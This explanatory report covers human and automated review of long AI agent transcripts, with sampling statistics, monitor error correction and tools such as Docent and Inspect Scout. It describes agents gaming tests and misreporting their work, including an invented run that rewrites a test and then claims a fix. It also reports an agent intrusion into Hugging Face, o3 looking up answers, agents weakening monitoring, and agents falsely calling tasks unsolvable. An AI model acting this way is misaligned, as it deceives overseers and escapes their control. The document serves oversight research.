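# Reviewing long AI agent transcripts: the limits of human reading and the use of automated auditing

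## What does an agent run record, and how much of it can people read?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by operating software. When a person asks it to repair a program or answer a research question, the agent runs a command, reads the output and picks its next step, and repeats this until it finishes or hits a limit. An agent run is one attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the end. The software around the agent stores a record of the run, called a transcript. Researchers also call it a log, a trace, a trajectory or a rollout.

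Companies that build agents and institutes that test them depend on transcripts to find out what an agent did. Some runs now last for days and leave transcripts that nobody has time to read in full. Reviewers have therefore turned to automated auditing, which uses software, usually another language model, to examine transcripts for misbehavior, errors or patterns.

A transcript can hold the instructions the model receives, the text it writes, the actions it takes, the output that other software returns, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026, *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*). The table below shows an invented run, far shorter than a real one.

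| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | The sales tax function returns wrong totals. Fix the function. Do not change the tests. |
| Reasoning | The test expects 107.00 and the function gives 107.01. I can't find the rounding error. If I change the expected value, the test will pass. |
| Tool call | Open the test file and replace 107.00 with 107.01 |
| Result | File saved |
| Tool call | Run all tests |
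| Result | 14 passed, 0 failed |
| Closing message | I fixed the function. All 14 tests pass. |

A tool call is an action the agent takes through software, here editing a file and running the tests. The reasoning is the model's chain of thought, the text it writes before it answers or acts. Whether reviewers can see this text depends on the model and on how the developer has set it up. An agent can also start other agents, called sub-agents, and give each one part of the task. Each sub-agent adds its own instructions, reasoning and tool calls to the record.

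### Why people read transcripts

In the invented run, the tests pass and the closing message reports a repair, but the agent broke its instructions and then misreported what it had done. A reviewer who saw only the result would count the run as a success. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, usually reports pass rates, the share of attempts in which an agent solves the task. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* warns that agents with similar pass rates can differ in how often they take disruptive actions, misreport progress or leave out important information. Such misbehavior shows up only in the steps, and so does poor work. *Annotrace* (2026), which presents a tool for labelling runs step by step, opens with a run that ends in a correct answer after eight wasted search cycles and a verification that the agent's own reasoning contradicts.

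People also read transcripts to check that a test measured what it should. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gave an example in 2025 when it released a transcript-analysis tool called Docent. OpenAI's GPT-4o was failing some tasks in InterCode, a benchmark of hacking ability, because the test environment lacked software packages that the agent tried to use. After Transluce added the packages, the share of tasks solved rose from 68.6% to 78%. Faults can also reveal to a model that it is being tested. Dubois and colleagues describe how error messages in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which researchers noticed only later.

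Failures need explaining too. AISI ran agents built on nine models through 71 hacking exercises, which produced 6,390 transcripts. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy violation detector in 30%. Several others gave up on hard tasks, and in around 30% of their messages they effectively claimed that nobody could solve the task with the information provided. An agent that refuses may still have the skill to do the task, and a body testing how dangerous a model could become mainly needs to know whether the model was unable to do the task or just didn't do it.

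### How long the transcripts are

Language models read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Published transcript sizes differ by a factor of more than 100. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of agents that search for information, annotators worked on failed runs averaging 73 messages and 65,100 tokens. Transluce wrote in 2025 that a single transcript can have hundreds of thousands of tokens. In a worked example from Dubois and colleagues, each attempt at a hacking exercise could use up to 2.5 million tokens.

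*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), from AISI and the company Meridian Labs, analyzes the longest run with a published count. In that run, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 attempted machine-learning research. It received a brief drawn from a finished but unpublished human paper and had to produce its own manuscript. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them from sub-agents. The main agent made 554 tool calls and started sub-agents 79 times.

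At 250 words a minute, an ordinary pace for prose, a person would need 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours, to read a million tokens (750,000 words). The other rows below use the same calculation.

| Transcript | Tokens | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Average failed search run (*SearchAuditor*) | 65,100 | 3.3 hours |
| A run of 300,000 tokens, within the range Transluce gives | 300,000 | 15 hours |
| Main agent's share of the research run (Pilditch and colleagues) | about 1.4 million | about 72 hours |
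| Upper limit for one hacking attempt (Dubois and colleagues) | 2.5 million | 125 hours |
| The whole research run (Pilditch and colleagues) | about 13 million | about 650 hours |

At 40 hours a week, 650 hours is a little over 16 working weeks for one transcript.

The estimate is rough and could be too high or too low. Much of a transcript is code, file listings and program output, which a practiced reviewer skims. Agents also repeat themselves: they print the same file several times or redraft the same page. In the research run, about three quarters of the tokens that Pilditch and colleagues could assign to an activity went into writing and reviewing the manuscript, so a reader would meet many near-copies of one paper. But a reviewer who has to judge whether code is correct will read much more slowly than 250 words a minute. The token count also depends on what is included. Pilditch and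 colleagues put the run at almost 13 million tokens overall but at 14.5 million in their breakdown by activity, which would add 75 hours. Even a reviewer who skimmed at ten times normal reading speed would need 65 hours, more than a week and a half of work, for this one run.

Reviewers usually have more than one transcript to read. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI afterwards let outside researchers examine the record. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the research organization Redwood Research had about 1,300 transcripts to review for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR describes each transcript as "extremely long"; OpenAI redacted the exact sizes. The three reviewers spent six days on OpenAI's premises.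 If they worked eight-hour days, they had 144 hours in total, or less than seven minutes per transcript, which is enough time to read about 1,700 words.

### Why long runs are also harder to follow

Length is a bigger problem because a reader can't divide a transcript into pieces and judge each piece alone. Pilditch and colleagues stress that reviewers have to connect events at distant points. In the invented run above, one row separates the order not to change the tests from the edit that changes them. In a real run, thousands of entries may lie between them, and neither entry looks odd without the other. Ten reviewers who each read a tenth of the transcript could all miss the violation.

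The agent may no longer be able to see the early entries, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a run outgrows that window, the software replaces earlier material with a summary and the agent continues from the summary. Pilditch and colleagues counted eight of these replacements, called compactions, in the research run. A reviewer therefore has to track both what happened and what the agent could still see at each point. For example, if the agent edited the tests after a summary dropped the rule about them, the software would need fixing, whereas the same edit with the rule still in the context window would be evidence about the model.

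Sub-agents divide the record further. The research run involved 131 separately logged sessions (the sub-agents, some scheduled tasks and the main agent's own chats), which passed work to one another through shared files. Pilditch and colleagues extracted 922 cases in which one session opened a file that another had written. Automated labelling assigned a purpose to 364 of these and left 558 unclear, partly because the tool did not parse some commands and messages, and partly because the stored record omitted what a sub-agent had read or handed back. An instruction to a sub-agent is also weak evidence of what the sub-agent then did. To check whether a sub-agent fixed the faults that a reviewer sub-agent had found, a person must locate the criticism in one session, the revision in another and the changed file in a third.

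The remaining difficulty is that reviewers need expertise. The research run concerned a way to detect when changes in incoming data harm a particular family of models for tabular data. Few people could judge whether the agent's experiments made sense, and those people have other work to do. Reviewers also have to check some things outside the transcript. Pilditch and colleagues looked up the 46 references in the agent's manuscript in public registries of scholarly work and could not confirm 18 of them, compared with 4 of 69 for the human paper. A missing entry does not prove that the agent made up the reference, so someone still has to look for each of the 18.

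Even knowledgeable readers may disagree about a run. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science searched long failed runs for the step that caused the failure. They had the full history and model-written summaries to help them navigate it. At least two students labeled each of 294 runs, which gave 310 pairs of answers to compare. The two students named exactly the same step in 40.3% of pairs, and their answers were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. They agreed on which agent was responsible in 66.1%. Tracing a failure to its origin is harder than noticing a forbidden action, so people looking for misbehavior may well agree more often. Still, it is unsafe to treat one person's reading of a long run as the truth, given these figures.

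### How long people actually take

A few research teams have published how long their reviewers spent on each run. The shortest time, 8 to 12 minutes, comes from *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of fabricated information in industrial workflows shared by several agents. Reviewers for *Counsel* (2026) took about 20 minutes for a run from τ-bench, a customer service test, and about 30 minutes for one from DA-Code, where agents write code to analyze data. To help them, the screen showed errors that a judge model had already flagged, and they assessed those flags in context. These times are for small runs and don't carry over to runs of millions of tokens. Even at 20 minutes each, AISI's 6,390 transcripts would take 2,130 hours to review, about a year of one person's work, and AISI notes that many of them were as long as a novel.

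In one project, careful review took far longer than the recorded work. *AgentHorizon* (2026) reports the hours spent on 850 recordings of people doing computer tasks, which the project used to test automated judges. The recordings total 166 hours, or about 12 minutes each. For each recording, the first review took 1.7 hours, a second review took 1.2 hours, and sorting the mistakes into categories took another quarter of an hour. Reviewers therefore spent about 16 hours on every hour of recorded activity. The contractor supplied these numbers itself, and they include extra passes made while reviewers settled on common standards. A benchmark also needs cleaner labels than a routine safety check does.

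Other teams decided against unaided reading. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, May 2025) argued that manual analysis could not keep up with the volume and complexity of agent output. Its annotators marked 841 errors in 148 transcripts. A year later, *Failure as a Process* (2026) covered 1,794 runs by coding agents, with more than 63,000 steps, and called manual annotation alone "prohibitively expensive". Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two people read each complete run and decided every label themselves. For *SearchAuditor*, the same model proposed regions of a transcript where an error might lie, and a single annotator checked each proposal against the record and could move or reject it.

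These arrangements save time but make the review somewhat less independent. A person who starts from a model's draft may accept the draft's account of what matters, so the reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* worked without seeing the model's verdict. The risk is greater when the model also selects which parts of the transcript people read, because the model and the reviewer can both miss an error elsewhere.

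### Run length and the supply of reviewers

The best-known measure of how much work agents can take on is METR's time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of its tasks, then fits a curve for each agent that predicts the chance of success from that length. The horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the horizon grew from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

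METR's newest results, from 20 November 2026, are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to The Information's account, relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold in a year. METR's first version of the chart, released in March 2025, showed a doubling about every seven months, or a little more than threefold growth a year.

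These estimates have wide margins of error. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update added tasks that METR estimates to be far longer, and models did worse on work that required judgment. Equal steps on the chart also may not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so that raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

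Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents manage in real work at OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lends this some support. It estimates that agents' success rate in October was 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These estimates put the task length at which agents succeed half the time closer to a few hours than to a week.

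The dispute matters less for the reading problem than it seems to, because a time horizon measures the hours a person would need, while the length of a transcript depends on other things, such as how many tokens the agent may spend and how many sub-agents it starts. Failed runs leave transcripts too, so an agent that succeeds on a third of its day-long tasks produces three long transcripts for every success. The failed runs are often the ones that somebody has to explain.

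Citing OpenAI's account, the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that agent activity at the company rose from 0.5 to 5.7 "agent workdays" per researcher per day. An agent workday is eight hours of continuous operation. It also reports that by mid-October more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least sixteen.

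The number of people who could read the transcripts grows more slowly than agent activity. Pilditch and colleagues call this the human attention bottleneck, because reviewers' time cannot rise in proportion to the volume of transcripts and the pace of new models. One rough measure of the time available for review, from OpenAI's report, is the working time that its staff recorded on safety and alignment. It grew by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area, and reading transcripts can be only part of that work. Agent activity per researcher grew about elevenfold, according to iXBT's figures. With agents doing 5.7 workdays of work per researcher each day, an OpenAI researcher who did nothing but review would have about ten minutes for each hour that the agents had run.

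## What can be learned from reading a sample?

Reviewers who can't read every transcript can read a random sample and draw conclusions about the rest. A sample gives good estimates of how often agents do common things, such as refusing a task, but it is much less likely to include something that happens once in thousands of runs.

### The chance of seeing a bad run

If an agent misbehaves in a share p of its runs, each run is clean with probability 1 − p. A reviewer who reads n runs picked at random will see only clean runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and at least one bad run with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives the latter probability for three sample sizes.

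| Share of runs that are bad | 30 runs read | 300 runs read | 3,000 runs read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

A reviewer who finds no misbehavior can use the same formula to put an upper limit on how common it could be. If the true rate were 3/n, a sample of n runs would be clean only about 5% of the time, so the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the rate is near 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean runs, the limit is about 1%. A behavior that occurs in one run in 1,000 would show up in a sample of that size only 26% of the time, but it would still produce 1,000 bad runs a year if the agent completed a million runs annually.

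The formula also assumes that the reader notices every bad run. The share of bad runs that a reviewer flags is called recall, and if it is below 100%, the reviewer needs a larger sample to support the same claim. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, allowed for this when they looked for faults in tests of AI agents, such as answers left where the agent could find them. To rule out a fault rate above 5%, they would have needed 60 clean transcripts with perfect readers. They assumed that people catch 80% of faults and that a scanner, here a language model prompted to look for one kind of fault, catches 50%, so they needed about 75 clean transcripts if people did the grading and 120 if the scanner did.

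Common behaviors take less reading to measure than rare ones. Mohl and colleagues calculate that a sample of about 200 transcripts gives a behavior's rate to within 5 percentage points if the true rate is under 10%, and to within about 8 points if it is as high as 40%. That is enough to distinguish an agent that refuses a tenth of its tasks from one that refuses a third.

### How long discovery takes on a fixed reading budget

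Discovery delay is the time from the first misbehavior until responsible people recognize it as such. If a team can read B tokens a day and each run is L tokens long, it can read B/L runs a day. If a share p of runs are bad, the team has to read 1/p runs on average to reach a bad one, so the expected wait is L/(Bp) days.

Whether this wait grows with run length depends on how p changes as runs get longer. If the chance of misbehavior per run stays constant, runs that are 50 times longer make the wait 50 times longer. But misbehavior might be equally likely at every token, with some tiny probability q. A run of L tokens is then bad with probability close to qL, as long as qL is small. Substituting qL for p in the formula cancels L, so the wait is 1/(Bq) days for runs of any length.

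The table uses a budget of 5 million tokens a day. Reading that much at 250 words a minute would take about 31 people working full time.

| Run length (tokens) | Runs read per day | Chance of misbehavior per run | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50 | 0.1% | 20 days |
| 5 million | 1 | 0.1% (unchanged) | 1,000 days |
| 5 million | 1 | 5% (grows with length) | 20 days |

These waits are averages. For a 95% chance of reading a bad run, the team must wait about three times as long, which is 60 days in the first and third rows and more than eight years in the second.

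Each assumption is plausible for some kinds of misbehavior. An agent writes one closing message per run, so a longer run doesn't give it more chances to lie in that message. But a longer run contains more access restrictions, and each one gives the agent a new chance to get around it. A later section describes evidence that agents misbehaved more when they worked longer, which favors the second assumption, though the chance of misbehavior is unlikely to rise in exact proportion to length.

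The delay can also be counted in bad runs. If the team reads a fraction f of all runs, each bad run has probability f of being read, so on average 1/f bad runs occur by the time the team sees one. A team that reads 1% of runs sees its first bad run after about 100 have occurred, whether bad runs are common or rare. If agents then produce ten times as much text and the team reads no more than before, f falls to 0.1% and the average rises to 1,000.

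### When the assumptions fail

The formulas treat runs as independent, but runs that share a task, a model version or a software fault tend to go wrong together. Suppose a sample of 300 clean runs consists of ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and all ten attempts at a task always have the same outcome. The sample then holds only 30 independent observations, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 10% instead of 1%.

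Events also cluster within runs. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) found this in the alarms of a detector for tool calls that leak information. At a nominal alarm rate of 5% of calls, independent alarms would have appeared in about 69% of episodes. They appeared in only 59% because they clustered in the same episodes. If misbehavior clusters in the same way, fewer runs contain any of it, so a random sample of runs is less likely to include one that does.

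The other assumption is that readers recognize every bad run they read. If they recognize only a fraction r of them, the expected wait becomes L/(Bpr), so missing half doubles the wait. Mohl and colleagues warn that their own graders may have overlooked faults, particularly in long transcripts full of code. Their scanners also found some problems that the graders would have found hard or impossible to identify without help.

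### Reading parts of a run

A team can cover more runs if it reads only part of each. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading some transcripts in full and just the start and end of others. They add that when a reviewer already knows which moment matters, reading about five turns on either side of it can be more useful than reading the whole transcript.

Whether partial reading helps depends on how the misbehavior is spread out. Some violations are obvious by themselves but take up only one short passage, which could fall anywhere in the run. A team that reads a random tenth of each run can cover ten times as many runs, but it has only a one-in-ten chance of reading the right passage in a bad run. On average, it therefore takes as long to find such a violation as a team that reads whole runs. Partial reading does better when a bad run contains many bad passages, because reading any one of them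 is enough. It does worse when the reader has to connect distant passages, such as a rule and the edit that breaks it.

Reading only the start and end is also a risky way to look for misbehavior. In the previous section's hypothetical run, a reader who saw only the instruction and the closing message would learn that someone asked for a repair and that the agent reported one, but would miss the edit to the tests in the middle.

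### Choosing riskier runs on purpose

Reviewers can find more misbehavior in the same reading time if they choose transcripts carefully. Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling from every score category, from runs of different lengths, and from runs that ended in errors or came close to a limit. They also suggest checking successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut, and oversampling categories that are rare but important.

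A sample chosen this way no longer resembles the whole set of runs, so reviewers have to weight the results. They usually divide the runs into groups, called strata, take a random sample from each, and count each sampled run as standing for several others in its group. Suppose a monitor model (a language model that reads runs and flags suspect ones) flags 500 of 10,000 runs, and reviewers read 100 flagged and 100 unflagged runs.

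| Group | Runs in group | Runs read | Bad runs found | Each stands for | Estimated bad runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 100 | 20 | 5 runs | 100 |
| Unflagged | 9,500 | 100 | 1 | 95 runs | 95 |

The estimate is 195 bad runs, or just under 2% of the total. Without the weights, 21 bad runs out of 200 would suggest a rate of 10.5%.

Reviewers can learn what the monitor missed only by reading unflagged runs. If they had read only flagged runs, they would have learned that a fifth of the flags were correct (the monitor's precision), but not what share of the bad runs the monitor caught. With both groups, they can estimate that it caught 100 of 195 bad runs, a recall of 51%.

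That estimate is very rough because the figure of 95 missed runs is based on a single transcript. The 95% confidence interval for one bad run in 100 is about 0.03% to 5.4%, so the monitor could have missed from 2 to about 520 bad runs. Even if the figure for flagged runs is exactly right, the monitor's recall could be anywhere from 16% to 98%.

Real audits also struggle to find enough faults. Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 confirmed faults to measure a scanner's recall. If 10% of transcripts had faults, people would have to screen about 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts to find that many. Mohl and colleagues deliberately included flagged transcripts, aiming to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged for each benchmark and scanner, but they still struggled to reach 100 faults. For one scanner, which looked for broken tools, they estimated a recall of 74%, with an interval from 42% to 100%.

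*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) used a smaller check on its three judge models, each of which labeled runs for one behavior, such as editing files when the agent should only have been answering. For each judge, a person read four flagged runs, three unflagged runs and three borderline cases without seeing the judge's verdicts. The study then weighted the results to represent all of its runs. A check this small can expose a badly broken judge, but it isn't enough to establish that a judge is good. Even if the person had agreed with all four flags, the judge's true precision could be as low as 47% at 95% confidence. In one disagreement the person was wrong, having ignored file edits that seemed immaterial even though the written definition included them.

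### Correcting a flag rate for known errors

Reviewers can use the flags from a monitor or scanner to estimate how common misbehavior is across all runs. They first need to measure its recall and its false positive rate, which is the share of harmless runs that it flags.

For one of their scanners, which looked for runs where the agent had improper access to the answer, Mohl and colleagues estimated a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 16%. Suppose this scanner reads 1,000 new runs and flags 200. If x of the runs are truly bad, it should flag 0.70x of them, plus 0.16 × (1,000 − x) harmless ones. Setting the sum equal to 200 gives x = 74. The true rate is about 7.4%, little more than a third of the 20% that the scanner flagged. The general formula is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests:

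true rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) corrected for the errors language models make when grading other models' answers. They showed that uncorrected scores are too high when the thing being measured is rare and too low when it is common. Misbehavior is usually rare, so raw flag rates usually overstate how often it occurs.

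The correction is sensitive to small errors in its inputs. The interval for the scanner's false positive rate ran from 14% to 18%. With recall held at 70%, the corrected rate falls from 10.7% to 3.8% across that interval. If the scanner flagged fewer than 16% of runs, the formula would give a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaced such results with zero when correcting a model's judgments of whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar.

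More machine labels can't remove this uncertainty, because it comes from the human labels. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the judge has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%, and labels 30% of items positive. Even with unlimited machine labels, they needed about 200 human labels to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points.

Prediction-powered inference uses the same kinds of labels differently. Reviewers label a random sample of runs, subtract the share they find bad from the share the model flags in that sample, and then subtract this difference from the model's flag rate over all runs. If the model flags 20% of all runs and 22% of the sample, and reviewers find 8% of the sample bad, the estimated share of bad runs is 20% − (22% − 8%) = 6%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the two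 methods for model judges and proved that prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance in large samples.

That result assumes the labeled runs are a random sample of the runs in question. Lee and colleagues found that prediction-powered inference can become biased when the labeled and unlabeled sets differ, for example because bad runs have become more common since the labeling. The Rogan-Gladen estimator still works in that case if the judge's recall and false positive rate have not changed.

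This condition can fail when the agent changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two language models on biology questions and found that judges were much better at grading one than the other. When he corrected both models' scores with a single set of error rates, one comparison ranked the weaker model higher with high confidence. An audit team that measured its monitor on last year's agents would run the same risk, especially if the monitor's recall falls as transcripts get longer, which a later section examines. Labeling a fresh sample for each new agent and each large change in run length is safer, but it uses up reading time that the monitor was supposed to save.

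### An audit that people checked by sampling

In November 2026, Liu, He and colleagues had to choose between full review and sampling for their paper *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*. They had each agent complete tasks with a guide in view, removed the guide from the records of its successful runs, and then trained the agent on those records. The trained agents sometimes cited the guide anyway, with phrases like "according to the skills", although they could not see it. The researchers used the language model Kimi-K2.7-Code to find these false references. Because agent transcripts are very long, they judged exhaustive human review "impractical" and checked a sample of the model's labels.

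People read 260 flagged passages from different tasks, models and training methods, each with the context the agent had seen, and agreed with 255 of the flags (98%). To look for misses, a second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reread 1,245 test runs, totaling 21,419 turns, in which Kimi had found nothing. It flagged five of these runs (0.40%), and people confirmed that all five contained false references.

The check of flagged passages is strong evidence of high precision. The check for misses is weaker, because people read only the runs on which the two models disagreed. If both models overlooked the same reference, nobody would have found it, so the miss rate of 0.40% is a minimum. To show by human reading alone that the rate was no higher than that, reviewers would have had to read about 750 unflagged runs without finding a miss. The second model also didn't reread any runs from the study's visual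 puzzles, which took six to eight times as many tokens to audit as the other tasks.

When misbehavior is rare, a low miss rate among unflagged runs can also hide a larger gap in recall, because even a few misses are a large share of the bad runs. On an online shopping test with 500 runs per agent, the recheck raised one agent's count of bad runs from 230 to 231, which makes no practical difference. For an agent with corrected training, the count rose from 17 to 19, so Kimi had missed at least a tenth of the bad runs. The comparison between the two agents still holds, as Liu and colleagues point out.

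### Rare and coordinated acts

Some of the acts that matter most may happen only once. An agent that breaks into another company's computers does harm the first time, and a team that reads 1% of runs at random has only a 1% chance of reading that run. Risk-weighted sampling raises the chance if something marks the run as unusual, such as a connection to an unfamiliar address, but lowers it if the run looks routine, because the team spends more of its time on runs that look riskier.

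Coordination between agents is even harder to catch. Suppose one agent copies a password into a shared file and another uses it an hour later, and each step looks harmless unless the reader has seen the other. If reviewers sample 1% of runs, the chance of including both is 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. Reviewers can improve on this by sampling groups of linked runs, such as all those that touched the same files or ran in the same hour, and reading each group in full, but they will have time for far fewer groups than single runs. The research run described in the previous section, with its 131 sessions and almost 13 million tokens, would take the 31 full-time readers more than two and a half days to read.

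## How do transcript-search tools work, and what have they found?

Sampling leaves most transcripts unread. A transcript-search tool lets a reviewer ask the same question about every transcript in a collection. A language model reads each transcript and answers the question, and people then open the passages that the answers cite. Transluce makes one such tool, Docent. AISI and Meridian Labs make two others, Inspect Scout and Transect.

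### Docent

Transluce released Docent in March 2025. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presented it as a way to find broken tasks, faulty agent software and unexpected behavior within minutes. A user loads transcripts along with metadata, such as the model's name and score, and types a request in plain language, such as asking why one model does worse than another. Since June 2026, when Transluce published *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026), a coding agent has turned such requests into short programs made up of query steps and reading steps. A query step filters, groups or counts records without a language model. A reading step sends each row that a query returns to a language model.

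Transluce's *Analysis Plans* shows how the steps fit together in a search for agents that try to open missing files:

1. A query selects 100 transcripts.
2. A reading step makes 100 separate model calls. Each call receives one transcript and asks whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist and, if so, which files and why.
3. A query gathers the 100 answers into one row.
4. A reading step makes a single model call, which sees all the answers at once and groups them by cause.

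Users can split each group again in the same way. Transluce's *Docent Agent* recommends continuing until each group describes a failure specific enough for a developer to fix. Users can approve each reading step before it runs. If they change the program later, Docent repeats only the affected steps.

The final report cites the runs behind each claim, but a step can cite only what it received. In the example, the fourth step receives answers but no transcripts, so a reader who doubts one of its groups has to go back to the second step to find the original passages. The reader also has to check that each passage supports the claim.

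Docent's best-known finding, described earlier, is that missing software packages had lowered GPT-4o's score on the InterCode hacking tasks. Transluce tested this explanation by installing the packages and running the agent again, so the evidence for it is stronger than for most findings from transcript search.

Transluce later investigated why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. It used Docent to find tasks where the newer model did worse and to compare that model's failed runs with the older model's successful ones. According to a summary on the talent page of 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics video channel, the newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs and the older one in 29%, and Transluce blamed the time-outs for the lower score. Some of the timed-out runs might have failed anyway, so the best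 check would be to rerun both models with more time, just as Transluce reran InterCode with the packages installed.

Once reviewers know which behavior they are looking for, they can also measure how often it occurs. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* applied model judges to 8,600 transcripts of real coding work, some from the public SWE-chat dataset and some from Transluce's own staff. One judge looked for agents that oversold their success, for instance by declaring unfinished work complete. It found severe cases in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat transcripts and 0.1% of 3,627 Transluce transcripts. A second judge looked for agents that weakened monitoring or review without permission. It found severe cases in 1.9% of 4,990 SWE-chat transcripts and 0.0% of 3,671 Transluce transcripts.

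The first judge flagged so few SWE-chat transcripts that if it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, more than half of its flags would be false. But it flagged only 0.1% of Transluce's own transcripts, so its false positive rate there can't have been much higher than that. Most of the SWE-chat flags are therefore probably correct, unless something about those transcripts causes more false alarms.

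### Inspect Scout and the seven steps

Inspect Scout runs scanners, which are functions that take a transcript, or part of one, and return a finding. A text-matching scanner might search the output of an agent's commands for "command not found" and list the missing programs. Other scanners ask a language model a question about the transcript. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes ready-made scanners for refusals, for signs that a model has detected that it is being tested, and for calls to unavailable tools.

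The guide by Dubois and colleagues divides the work into seven steps. Its running example uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises in which an agent has to find a secret string called a flag.

1. **Define the purpose.** Scores were unexpectedly low, and the researchers wanted to know whether they could trust them.
2. **Organize the transcripts.** They removed incomplete runs and built a database of 1,247 transcripts from four models.
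3. **Explore.** They read some low-scoring runs and saw agents decline steps as "too dangerous". A scanner that searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many different words.
4. **Refine the question.** "Can we trust the scores?" became a question about whether agents were failing because they refused.
5. **Develop a scanner.** A language model read each whole transcript and chose one of four labels: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal or critical refusal. Scanners sometimes carried on with the hacking task instead of grading it, so the researchers made the instructions more explicit.
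6. **Validate it.** A researcher labeled transcripts by hand to compare with the scanner's labels. On 400 samples, the scanner scored 0.998 for whether the agent refused, on a measure called F1 that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. It chose the right one of the four labels 99.0% of the time.
7. **Use the results.** The researchers could rerun the refused tasks or compare refusal rates between models.

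It is unclear which model the accuracy figures describe, because the guide names GPT-5 as the scanner's model but credits the scores to Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers also saw in the validation results that some agents abandoned the exercise and claimed it was unsolvable, so they widened the definition of indirect refusal to include this and tested the scanner on the same validation set again. That second test doesn't measure how well the new definition works on transcripts the researchers had not yet studied.

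Dubois and colleagues also recommend making the scanner cite the passage that supports its answer, because scanners sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript. If reviewers switch models, they should validate the scanner again. The guide leaves open how quickly accuracy falls as transcripts get longer, a question discussed in a later section.

### Turning "did the agent look up the answer?" into a scanner

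In late 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), searched its old test records for agents that had cheated, including by looking up the answers.

That question is too vague for a scanner because agents use the internet for many legitimate reasons. An agent repairing a software library may need to download other packages. But if it downloads a newer version of the library it is repairing, it can read how somebody else fixed the fault. OpenAI's o3 did this in some of CAISI's tests. It used the same installation command that an honest agent would use, so a text search for that command would flag honest agents as well.

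CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how CAISI staff narrowed what their scanner flagged. They started with an "overzealous" scanner, such as one that flagged any internet search, because they could remove false alarms later but might never learn about a kind of cheating the scanner missed. People read the flagged passages and wrote examples of what should and should not count as cheating on each test. Several models reviewed each transcript independently, and when the models disagreed, staff looked for an unclear rule and rewrote it.

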